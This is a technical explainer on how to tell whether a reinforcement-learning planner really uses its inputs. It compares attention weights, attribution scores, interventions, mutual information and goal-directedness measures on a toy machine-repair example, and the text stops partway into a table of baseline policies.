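# Explaining reinforcement-learning planners that use few of their input features

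## What it means for a planner to use its inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts, receives a numerical score from its surroundings, and is adjusted by a training algorithm so that it takes actions with good scores more often. The method suits problems in which one decision changes the situation for the next, such as playing a board game, controlling a robot or maintaining a machine.

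A planner is a program trained in this way whose actions are successive decisions in a longer plan. A maintenance planner reads a machine's sensors and chooses each week whether to repair it. A treatment planner reads a patient's symptoms and test results and picks the next drug or dose. A taxation planner reads incomes and prices in a simulated economy and sets the tax rates for the coming year.

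A reinforcement-learning planner may receive dozens of input features but respond to only one or two of them, or to none. Sometimes this is a success, because training has found a short rule that is sufficient for the task. But a planner could also respond to few or no inputs because it follows a fixed schedule, acts at random, or applies an arbitrary mapping unrelated to the task. Anyone relying on the planner will want to know which of these explains its behavior, and that question has to be stated carefully.

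### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the condition of the planner's surroundings at a given moment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes states as sets of features, each with its own range of possible values. A *feature* is one numbered component of the planner's input, such as a temperature, an age, or a yes-or-no flag. Planners often receive only part of the state, called the *observation*.

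The taxation planner that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained is a good concrete case. Its observation contains market prices, the current tax rates and the wood, stone and money that each simulated worker holds, but not the workers' skill levels. Its *action*, at the start of each simulated year, is to choose one of 22 settings for each of seven income brackets. Its *reward*, the number that comes back after each step, is the change in a measure of social welfare. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, which in this economy lasts ten tax years. (Many algorithms count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones.)

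A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action given what the planner observes, usually written π(a | o) for action a and observation o. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Training starts with roughly arbitrary numbers and adjusts them over many episodes so that actions that led to higher returns become more probable.

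In its basic form, the algorithm trains the policy only to increase the return, so the policy may end up not using a feature that cannot raise it. The policy may also end up not using a helpful feature if the feature's value never became apparent in the training episodes.

Planners also differ in whether they need observations at all. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) distinguishes *closed-loop* control, in which actions depend on observations made during the episode, from *open-loop* control, which follows a list of actions fixed before the episode begins. An open-loop planner cannot react to surprises, but it needs no sensors, and its list is easier to find because it requires one action per time step rather than one for every possible state. If the surroundings are perfectly predictable, open-loop control can perform as well as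 closed-loop control. In the paper's example, a motor must swing a pendulum upright, and a fixed sequence of pushes does this flawlessly when there are no disturbances.

When outcomes depend on chance, a planner can earn more by observing them, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows with an example. A planner makes two moves, each up or down. If it starts with down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, it lands in one of two places with equal probability. In one, a second up earns 30 and a down earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. An open-loop plan that starts with up therefore earns 15 on average, so the best open-loop plan is to start with down and earn 20. A closed-loop planner goes up, observes where it has landed, and earns 30 every time, 10 more than the best open-loop plan.

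### One machine, two worlds, six planners

We compare methods using a much smaller planner than the one in the simulated economy. In each period it either repairs a machine or leaves it alone. It receives four binary features: *worn*, *odd period*, *A* and *B*. The reward is 1 if the planner repairs a worn machine or leaves a sound one alone, and 0 otherwise. Repairs do not affect wear in later periods, so the return is the number of correct decisions. This is unrealistic, but it keeps every figure easy to check by hand.

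In the *independent world*, the four features are independent and each is on half the time, so all sixteen combinations are equally common. In the *alternating world*, the machine is worn in every odd period and no even one, and A and B remain independent coin flips.

Six planners cover the cases.

| Planner | When it repairs | Average reward per period, independent world | Average reward per period, alternating world |
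|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | if the machine is worn | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy rule | follows Rule 60% of the time, otherwise tosses a fair coin | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Schedule | in odd periods | 0.5 | 1 |
| Constant | always | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arbitrary | if exactly one of A and B is on | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Noisy rule scores 0.8 because it is right whenever it follows Rule (60% of the time) and right by luck on half of the remaining 40%. Schedule is an open-loop planner because anyone with a calendar could write out all its actions before the episode starts. It uses its input only in the narrow sense that it reads one of the four features. Constant is also open-loop.

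### Why "is it following a real policy?" is the wrong question

A planner that seems to ignore its inputs still follows a policy in the formal sense, because a policy is any rule that gives a probability for each action under each observation. Coin's rule is to assign probability 0.5 to repair for every observation. Constant and an untrained neural network also have policies. The definition does not require a planner to be competent, although asking whether it follows a real policy can sound like a question about competence.

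Three narrower questions do have informative answers. Is the output reproducible? Does it depend on the input? Does that dependence serve the task?

Reproducibility means that a planner takes the same action whenever it is given the same observation. Rule, Schedule, Constant and Arbitrary all pass. Coin does not, and neither does Noisy rule, which repairs a worn machine 80% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time. A fair test has to change the seed, the starting value from which a computer produces "random" numbers, because a program restarted with the same seed will repeat its coin tosses exactly.

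Input dependence is how much the action distribution changes when the input changes, and it can be expressed in bits as mutual information. It is zero for Constant and Coin. It is substantial for Noisy rule, whose probability of repair rises from 20% to 80% when *worn* switches on. Neither reproducibility nor input dependence therefore implies the other. Constant is perfectly reproducible although its action never depends on the input, and Noisy rule depends on the right feature even though its action can vary when the input stays the same.

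Arbitrary shows why we also need to ask about the task. It is reproducible and responds to two of its four features, and an observer who looked only at its actions might well admire its consistency, but it earns 0.5, the same as Coin. To tell whether a dependence serves the task, we also have to look at the world the planner acts in. Schedule's reliance on the calendar is useless in the independent world but earns full marks in the alternating one.

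Rule and Schedule act identically to each other in every period of the alternating world, so nobody could tell them apart from a record of their actions, however long. Someone would have to show each of them a worn machine in an even period, which never happens in that world without intervention.

### Three senses of "attending to a feature"

People discussing input dependence often ask whether the planner "attends to" a feature. The phrase can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

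A planner's "use" of an input may refer to the input's *attention weight*. Some neural networks, especially transformers, contain attention layers. An attention layer turns each input j into a vector v_j, gives it a weight α_j between 0 and 1 (the weights add up to 1), and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors. A feature with a large α_j receives high attention. A network without attention layers has no such weights, but it may depend on its inputs just as much.

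A planner's use of a feature may refer to the feature's *attribution score*, a number that credits it with part of the policy's output. There are many formulas for such scores, some based on the slope of the output as the feature varies and others on averages over many inputs.

Or it may mean that the action changes when the feature changes. Testing this requires an *intervention*, which means setting the feature to a chosen value, leaving the others as they were, and observing what the policy does. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) did this with agents in small grid mazes, giving the network each observation twice, once unchanged and once with a single bit flipped, and measuring the distance between the two sets of action probabilities. A distance of zero means that the bit made no difference in that situation. Of the three senses, this is the one that tests input dependence directly.

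Attention weights can mislead because the layer multiplies each weight α_j by a vector v_j. If v_j is close to zero, even a large α_j passes on almost nothing. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) documented this in models that answer questions about images. A few image patches drew at least a hundred times their even share of attention, although they lay outside the object in question. In four of the models, these patches held between 24% and 76% of all the attention on the image. When the researchers edited the networks to remove that attention, accuracy moved by at most three percentage points and the output probabilities hardly changed. In the Gemma-4 models, however, similar patches carried vectors of ordinary size, and the networks used them. A high weight alone therefore doesn't show how much a network uses an input.

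Attention is also harder to interpret in deep transformers. After several layers, the vector at each position mixes many inputs, so attention to that position is no longer attention to one feature. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), attention scores matched the learned dependencies fairly well in one-layer transformers but gave little information about them in deep ones.

Even in a two-layer network, the inputs that get the most attention may not be the ones that most affect the output. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to classify elliptic curves, objects from number theory, using a list of 128 numbers for each curve. Konda then measured the effect of each position by copying the network's internal activation there from one curve's run into another's and recording how far the output moved. Position 31 had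 the largest effect, 0.034, with an attention weight below 0.01. Position 11 had the highest weight, 0.101, and an effect below 0.01. The tabulated weights come from only one of the network's eight attention heads, so position 31 may exert some of its influence through another. Attention correctly picked out prime-numbered positions as the important group, and position 13 ranked near the top on both measures, but attention did not correctly rank the positions within the group.

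*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights in recurrent networks, which read their input in sequence, correlated only weakly with measures of input importance based on gradients or on deleting inputs. The correlation was somewhat stronger in simpler networks. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) applies the same caution to reinforcement-learning policies and adds that very different patterns of attention can produce the same prediction.

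Attribution scores and interventions can also disagree, as they do for Arbitrary. One possible score compares the average action when A is on with the average action when A is off. Arbitrary repairs half the time in both cases, because B is on half the time, so the score for A is zero. The score for B is zero for the same reason. Yet flipping A alone always reverses the decision, a dependence that the averages hide.

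Some evidence suggests a similar gap in large networks, though it concerns internal components and not input features. For two reward models (networks that grade a language model's answers), *reward-lens* (2026) ranked 64 components by attribution and again by the effect of intervening on them. The average rank correlations between the two orderings were −0.26 and −0.03, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Each correlation was computed from a single pair of answers, which is limited evidence, but a dependable attribution score should still have produced higher correlations.

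### When a planner may properly ignore a feature

Even if an intervention shows that a planner ignores most of its input features, this is a fault only if those features could have raised its return, and often they could not have.

Some features are irrelevant, such as A and B, which have no connection with wear in either world. Others are redundant because another feature carries the same information. In the alternating world, *worn* and *odd period* always agree, so a planner needs only one of them. A feature may also be predictable from time alone, so a planner with a clock doesn't need the sensor. This is how Schedule gets a perfect score in the alternating world without reading the machine's state.

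A subset of features is *sufficient* if, once its current values and the action are known, the remaining features add no information about the reward or the subset's own next values. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a result that Ma and colleagues proved in 2023, that if a subset is sufficient, some optimal policy depends only on that subset. In the independent world, *worn* is sufficient by itself. In the alternating world, *worn* and *odd period* are each sufficient, so two different one-feature policies tie for best.

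The guarantee does not cover leaving out necessary features. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves that omitting even one can lower the best achievable return. The proof uses a switch that determines which of two actions is right. A planner that observes the switch always chooses correctly, while one that does not must take the same action in both cases, so its return is the average of the two. Hiding *worn* in the independent world lowers the best possible score from 1 to 0.5 for the same reason.

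Sufficiency is a stricter condition than a planner needs, since a feature can affect the outcome without affecting the choice of action. Bleile (2025) builds on this in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability* with a condition called *relative ignorability*. Informally, missing parts of the state are relatively ignorable when leaving them out does not change the estimated best action.

Bleile's example is a doctor choosing between chemotherapy and immunotherapy for a patient whose genetic markers are unknown. If the markers affect how fast the disease advances but not how the patient responds to either drug, knowing them would improve the doctor's forecast but not change the best treatment. If a certain mutation makes immunotherapy the better drug, two patients with identical symptoms can need different treatments, and a doctor who doesn't know their markers could give one of them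 the wrong drug.

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. Bleile's main theorem shows that it still settles on the optimal policy when the missing parts are relatively ignorable and the usual technical conditions hold, including that the learner keeps trying every observed combination of state and action. In an illustrative simulation on a grid of four squares, the learner knew its position but not a second variable, the "mode". The average return was 9.79, close to the maximum, when the mode had no effect on movement, and 7.06 when one of the two modes reversed the direction of every move.

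The formal definition equates two averages of an estimator, one with the missing parts and one without. The examples rely on a slightly different condition, that the best action is unchanged. Bleile also concludes that Q-learning succeeds "if and only if" the formal condition holds, but the theorem covers only the "if". There is not yet a way to detect the condition automatically, and Bleile says that establishing it takes domain knowledge or a test. For judging a planner, though, the intuitive version about the best action is the useful one. If the best action is the same for every value of a feature, a policy that ignores the feature loses nothing.

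Designers sometimes apply such a test before training. Zheng and colleagues left the map of their simulated world out of the taxation planner's observation because omitting it had not affected performance in pilot runs. That result was enough to justify the omission, even if the map was informative.

Whether a planner uses an input depends on the situations in which it will act, and a trained planner's own behaviour affects which situations those are. One of Suau's mazes is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its location and whether it holds the key, and it earns the reward only by reaching the door with the key. In training it always starts near the key. Once it has learned to fetch the key first, being further down the corridor implies that it has the key, so it can ignore the key feature without losing reward.

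Some of Suau's agents, those whose training used the raw expected return of each action, learned to do this. They did well from the usual starting point and badly when an episode began at the door end without the key. Agents whose training used the *advantage*, the amount by which an action beats the average for its situation, generally kept using the feature and coped with both starts. Suau tested three simple mazes built to provoke the problem, so the comparison between training methods may not carry over to larger tasks. The problem is easy to reproduce in the repair example, where Schedule earns 1 per period while wear follows the calendar and 0.5 once it no longer does.

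## What recorded behaviour can show

The easiest evidence to collect about a planner is a log of its observations and actions. A reasonably long log can be enough to establish whether the planner's actions are reproducible and how much they depend on its input. It is harder to tell from a log whether that dependence helps with the task, and some planners with quite different rules produce identical logs.

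### Repeating one input

To test reproducibility, an analyst can give the planner the same observation 20 times, with a new random seed each time, and count the different actions it chooses. Coin has about two chances in a million of choosing the same action all 20 times. Noisy rule, which repairs a worn machine 80% of the time, has about one chance in 87. Rarer deviations are harder to detect, and a planner that departs from its usual action 1% of the time still chooses the same action all 20 times in 82% of tests.

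The four deterministic planners all pass the test, but it detects only noise. A lookup table filled in at random would also pass, because its entries stay fixed when the planner acts.

An evaluator can run a stochastic policy by drawing each action according to its probabilities or by always taking the most probable one. The second method removes the noise before it can be counted. Suppose a barely trained network gives repairing the machine a probability of 0.501 and leaving it alone 0.499. If the evaluator draws at random, the network behaves like Coin. If the evaluator takes the most probable action, the network repairs 20 times out of 20 and appears consistent. On another observation, the arbitrary values with which training began might reverse the two probabilities, and the network would then leave the machine alone 20 times out of 20. The resulting mapping from inputs to actions is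 deterministic but no better than Arbitrary. Taking the most probable action can be sensible in use (it turns Noisy rule into Rule and raises its reward from 0.8 to 1), but it makes a consistency test almost useless.

Estimating the action probabilities themselves is safer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this for agents that had to cross grids with obstacles. It estimates an agent's policy from the frequency of each action over all the runs on a grid, then compares that policy with the optimal one. On larger grids and grids with more obstacles, the actions were more scattered and the estimated policies were further from optimal.

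### Entropy and mutual information

Repeating one observation gives no information about how the action changes from one observation to another. Information theory supplies the measure for that. Let S stand for the whole observation and A for the action (not the feature of the same name). The *entropy* of the action,

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

is the uncertainty, in bits, of someone who has to guess the action without seeing the input, where P(a) is the overall frequency of action a. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain action has an entropy of 0. The *conditional entropy*, H(A|S), is the average uncertainty of someone who does see the input. Mutual information is the difference:

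I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives an equivalent formula, Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/P(a)], which compares the planner's action probabilities at each input with its overall action probabilities and averages the result. The results for the six planners in the independent world are as follows.

| Planner | H(A) | H(A\|S) | I(S;A) |
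|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy rule | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Schedule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arbitrary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noisy rule's 80–20 choice has an entropy of 0.722 bits, which leaves 0.278 bits out of 1. The entropy of the actions alone would be a poor guide, because it is 1 bit for both Rule and Coin.

Arbitrary scores as high as Rule only because S is the whole observation. The mutual information between its action and either feature A or feature B alone is zero, for the same reason that a simple attribution score missed both features. Neuroscientists use the term *synergy* for information that exists only in a combination of sources. An analyst who checks features one at a time will miss it. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate synergy from limited data in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian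 partial information decompositions*.

The result also depends on how varied the inputs are. If the machine were worn in only 1% of periods, Rule would almost never repair, and its mutual information would be 0.08 bits even though it responded correctly every time the machine was worn. A low figure may therefore mean that the logged inputs varied little. A policy may also have been trained to have low mutual information. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats I(S;A) as the complexity of a policy and adds a penalty for it to the training objective, so that the agent distinguishes between states only where doing so increases reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

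For a deterministic policy, H(A|S) is zero, so the mutual information between states and actions equals the entropy of the actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) used this equality to calculate the reward per bit earned by deterministic versions of its trained agents. Making a policy deterministic can greatly increase its mutual information. If the near-even network repairs with probability 0.501 on half its inputs and 0.499 on the other half, its mutual information is about three millionths of a bit, but this rises to one bit if an evaluator always takes the most probable action.

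### Estimating mutual information from a log

The figures in the table come from exact probabilities. A log contains only frequencies, and the obvious method, called the plug-in estimate, is to use them in the formulas in place of the probabilities. For a planner that ignores its input, this estimate is always too high on average. If Coin leaves a log of 500 records, there are about 31 for each of the sixteen observations. By chance, it will have repaired 60% of the time on some observations and 41% on others, and the plug-in estimate counts those differences as dependence.

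*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the size of the error. For N independent records, it is roughly (|S| − 1)(|A| − 1)/(2N) nats, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible inputs and actions. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. With 16 inputs, 2 actions and 500 records, the error is 0.02 bits, which hardly matters. With 50 records, the formula gives 0.22 bits, and Coin begins to look like Noisy rule.

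The problem is much worse for a planner with dozens of features. Thirty binary features have over a billion combinations, so nearly every recorded observation occurs only once. The estimated H(A|S) is then close to zero, because each observation is paired with only one action, and Coin appears to have a full bit of mutual information. Bâ's formula does not help, since it assumes that N is large compared with the number of combinations. The analyst has to group the inputs into fewer categories or, where the software allows it, read the action probabilities directly from the policy.

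A shuffle test estimates what chance alone would produce. *fastMI* (2022) describes the procedure, which is to keep the inputs in place, shuffle the actions among them, recompute the estimate, and repeat. Shuffling breaks any real connection between input and action but preserves the number of records and the frequency of each action. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a neuroscience paper, shuffled its data 100 times, subtracted the average shuffled value as an estimate of the bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its unshuffled value exceeded all 100 shuffled values. A planner that did not use its input would pass that threshold about 1% of the time.

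Lorenz and colleagues found that subtracting the shuffled average tends to remove slightly too much, because the upward bias is greatest where there is least real information. Rule, for example, never varies its action for a given observation, so its log contains no accidental variation to correct, and subtracting 0.02 bits would lower its estimate from 1 bit to 0.98. Another correction recomputes the estimate on a half and a quarter of the data, then extrapolates to unlimited data. With enough records, it tends to err slightly upwards, so the two corrections together give a reasonable range.

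Shuffling single records can also mislead when the records form a sequence. If wear builds up slowly and a planner repairs in long runs without reading the sensor, wear and repairs will sometimes coincide by chance, and shuffling record by record makes the coincidence look like dependence. Swapping actions between whole episodes is safer, and it also exposes any dependence that a clock could supply. In the independent world, pairing the actions from one episode with the observations from another removes Rule's one bit but not Schedule's, because the calendar is the same in every episode.

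### RAGEN-2: varied reasoning that ignores the question

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used mutual information to find a failure in much larger systems that the usual measure, entropy, had missed. The paper studied language models that act as agents in puzzles, simulated shopping, web search, mathematics and programming. At each turn, the agent writes out some reasoning and then chooses an action. Engineers who train these agents by reinforcement learning often monitor the entropy of the reasoning, because they take varied reasoning as a sign of healthy training.

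Entropy of this kind measures only the variety for a single input. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning text, the total variety is H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X), and the usual measure tracks only H(Z|X). Wang and colleagues found that I(X;Z) could fall while H(Z|X) stayed high, which they call *template collapse*. The agent then produces varied reasoning that would suit any other problem equally well. Coin is a case of this in the repair example, since its actions are as varied as possible but unrelated to the machine.

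Nobody can tabulate the frequency of every possible paragraph, so the researchers built a proxy. They took a batch of problems, each with several pieces of reasoning, and had the model compute the probability of each piece given each problem in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the problem, each piece should be most probable given its own problem. One version of the proxy is the share of pieces for which this is true. With 64 problems, reasoning that did not depend on its input would score 1.56%, which is chance. A graded version measures how much more probable each piece is, on average, given its own problem than given the batch as a whole. Neither version requires a second model.

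The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for up to 400 rounds. In the runs without a remedy, the proxy gave an early warning, falling well before task success did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the proxy had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, which is moderate but too weak to predict how a particular run would turn out. The entropy measures had weak correlations in the wrong direction, from −0.11 to −0.14.

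Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a weak training signal. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem, so it learns little when every attempt earns about the same. Training also includes *regularisation*, terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied. These terms apply equally to every problem. When rewards hardly differ, they dominate the update and gradually erase what was specific to each problem.

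The measurements fit this account. When the researchers sorted problems by the variance of their rewards, the part of the update that came from the task grew with the variance, while the part that came from regularisation stayed flat. They then trained four models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and let each learn from only one quarter of the problems, ranked by variance. The model with the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of test puzzles and scored 0.95 on the proxy. The model with the lowest solved 11.0% and scored 0.73. (The third quarter did marginally worse than the fourth on the puzzles, at 10.7%, so success did not fall at every step, although the proxy did.)

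Before each update, the method ranks the problems by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, typically 90%. With the standard training algorithm, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and average success over four tasks by 6.9 percentage points. Average gains in the other text-only variants ranged from 0.8 to 5.5 points, with small losses on some tasks. Two variants of a model that can also read images gained about 30 and 36 points, but only on two tasks. When the researchers made one environment very random, the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts, because reward variance then reflects luck.

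Some of the paper's comparisons show that the proxy and performance do not always rise together. A different filter, which kept every problem but discarded middling attempts, raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8% while the proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering by the length of the reasoning raised the proxy from 0.54 to 0.91 but did not improve success. Dependence on the input is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for doing somewhat better at the task.

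All of these figures concern reasoning text, and the definition of Z excludes the action. An agent could therefore write boilerplate and still base its moves on the board. For a small planner with few actions, an analyst can calculate I(S;A) instead of using the proxy. The explanation may also apply to small planners, since their training often includes a similar bonus for varied actions, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

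### Measuring dependence that serves a goal

Mutual information gives Rule and Arbitrary the same score, so it cannot show that a dependence is useful. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that can, at least when the goal is known. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do.

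To turn this into a number, they need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. A perfect agent would be too strict a model, since an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. So for every level of expected utility that a policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. The resulting family runs from the worst possible performance, through pure chance, to the best, and its members assume nothing about the system except the goal and a degree of competence. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the margin by which the best-fitting member of the family predicts the actions better than a uniform guess would:

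MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(a|o) − log 1/|A| ) ].

Here U is the utility, π is the policy under study, π′ is a member of the family, and the sum is over the decisions in an episode. For a single decision, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), and a larger β means greater competence.

In the repair task, with the reward as the utility, each member of the family takes the correct action with some probability q. Noisy rule is correct 80% of the time, so the average log score of the prediction is 0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂ (1 − q). Its maximum is −0.722, at q = 0.8. A uniform guess scores −1, so Noisy rule scores the difference, 0.278 bits per decision. (MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and get the same amount, 0.19 nats.) Rule is always correct, so q = 1 predicts it perfectly and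 it scores 1 bit. Arbitrary is correct half the time, so the best q is 0.5 and it scores 0 bits.

| Planner | MEG, repair task, independent world | MEG, repair task, alternating world | MEG, any utility over inputs and actions, independent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy rule | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Schedule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 1 |

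Unlike mutual information, MEG can also detect goal-directedness in a planner whose actions don't depend on its input. If the machine were always worn, Constant would be the ideal planner. Its mutual information would still be zero, but its MEG for the repair task would be 1 bit, the maximum.

A planner that repaired every sound machine and no worn one would earn nothing but still score 1 bit, because it fails too consistently for chance to explain. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance. The score also falls as the task gets easier. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats, because more policies could now do well and success was weaker evidence of intent.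 Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable. The log supplies the actions, but constructing the family π′ also requires the ability to run other policies in the environment.

### Every policy is optimal for something

The last column of the table gives the scores when the goal is unknown and the analyst looks for the utility that fits best. Constant, Schedule and Arbitrary all rise to 1 bit. Arbitrary does so under a utility that assigns 1 to repairing when exactly one of A and B is on, and 1 to leaving the machine alone otherwise. Any deterministic planner can get a full score this way, and Coin and Noisy rule fall short only because of noise.

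This is an old difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. At least one always exists. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the trivial example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally optimal.

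Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not reveal an agent's preferences if the agent may be irrational. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a decision procedure that converts rewards into actions, and observe that any reward can be paired with a procedure that yields the observed behaviour. Three degenerate pairs are always available. The agent may greedily maximise a reward of 1 for whatever it does, it may have no preferences and simply act that way, or it may greedily minimise a reward that penalises whatever it does. Once we have a description of the behaviour, each of these takes only a few more lines to write down, so they are among the simplest explanations. The account a sensible person would give, with real goals and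 recognisable mistakes, is generally longer.

They assume complete knowledge of the policy, so neither more data nor tests in more environments would weaken their argument. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal. The designers of a trained planner have an important advantage over someone observing a human, because they wrote the reward function. They can ask whether Arbitrary serves the repair task without having to discover what else it might be for. The difficulty returns if they suspect that the planner has learned to pursue something other than its training reward.

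MacDermott and colleagues propose that the utility should depend only on outcomes, such as the states that follow, rather than on inputs and actions. In the repair example, if the utility may depend only on whether the decision was correct, Constant and Arbitrary fall back to zero, because they are correct exactly half the time and no preference about correctness predicts what they do. However, an analyst has to choose the outcomes in advance, and a planner directed at an outcome the analyst left out will look aimless.

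They also mention penalising complicated utilities, but that seems less promising here. "Repairing is good" is a simpler utility than "repairing worn machines is good", so the penalty would favour Constant over Rule.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that the choice of outcomes cannot be neutral and that no measure of this type is objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese in the mouse's maze, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its options. They also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. In their view, a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system and should not be treated as a property of the system.

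This criticism of the free search for goals seems right. It is weaker when the utility is the reward the designers specified and the decisions are plainly the planner's outputs, because the modeller then has few choices to make. A maintenance manager wants to know about fit, for example that Rule fits the repair task and Arbitrary does not. Rajcic and Søgaard's distinction between having a goal and being able to reach it still matters in practice, because a planner with a broken wear sensor would score zero on MEG for the repair task however well it had been trained.

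### Comparing ways of producing a policy

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure how goal-directed a policy is without naming a goal. They compare two random procedures that could have produced the policy. One picks a policy at random from all possible policies. The other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second procedure is more likely to produce it. A stricter variant uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, on the theory that an agent has to look further ahead to collect them.

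Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a realistic policy, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to identify which procedure produced the policy, and convert its estimate p into the ratio p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, solving half of them for random rewards and assigning random policies to the rest. The most informative feature was whether a policy ever chose an action that left the state unchanged. Policies made for a reward did this less, and tended to reach more states. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler model.

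In the repair example, the measure cannot tell the policies apart. Sixteen observations and two actions allow 65,536 deterministic policies. Since a repair affects nothing in later periods, a random reward for each combination of observation and action makes every policy optimal equally often. The ratio is therefore 1 for Rule, Schedule, Constant and Arbitrary. The measure depends on some actions leading to more future options than others, so it will not separate a good rule from a pointless one where a planner's decisions have few lasting consequences.

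### Different planners, identical records

In the independent world, mutual information and MEG together distinguish the planners fairly well. Coin and Constant have no mutual information, Arbitrary and Schedule have mutual information but no MEG for the repair task, and Rule has both. The two measures distinguish the planners less well in the alternating world.

In that setting, *worn* and *odd period* always agree, so only eight of the sixteen observations ever occur. A log can show what a deterministic planner does on those eight but contains no evidence about the other eight, so 2⁸, or 256, deterministic planners have the same log as Rule. Schedule is one of them. Another repairs only if the machine is worn *and* the period is odd, and a third repairs if either is true.

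No statistic can distinguish these planners, because every statistic is calculated from the same log. Rule and Schedule each have 1 bit of mutual information and 1 bit of MEG. Swapping whole episodes does not help, because wear now follows the calendar and Rule also keeps its 1 bit after the swap. Someone who initially thought Rule and Schedule equally likely would still think so after a million records, because each record is equally probable under both. Preferring the simpler planner does not help either, because each reads one feature.

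*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves a general version of this result for agents with unknown goals. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every history that can actually occur, no observed history carries information about which of the two the agent has. An observer can learn at most the entropy of the distinct behaviours, however many goals produce them. The two candidates here, Rule and Schedule, produce the same behaviour, so the limit is zero bits.

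This ambiguity is easier to resolve than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even when the whole policy is known. Rule and Schedule are different policies, so an intervention can tell them apart. Sometimes no intervention is needed, because wear departs from the calendar without one. In the independent world this happens in half of all periods, so the chance that ten records show no difference between the two planners is less than one in a thousand. If it happens in only 1% of periods, an analyst needs about 300 records for a 95% chance of seeing the planners differ at least once.

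## Comparison with policies that receive no observations

An analyst cannot tell from a log of observations and actions whether the observations increased the planner's return. To test this, the analyst can run other policies in the same environment, including some that receive no observations, and compare their returns. If a fixed list of actions gets as high a return as the planner, the planner's high return is not evidence that it uses its input.

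### Seven comparisons

| Comparison policy | What a clearly higher return for the planner rules out |
|---|---|
| Random, with every action equally likely | Undirected behaviour earns this much |
| Best constant action | One action is good enough in every situation |
| Random, with the planner's own action frequencies | The right mixture of actions is enough, whatever their timing |
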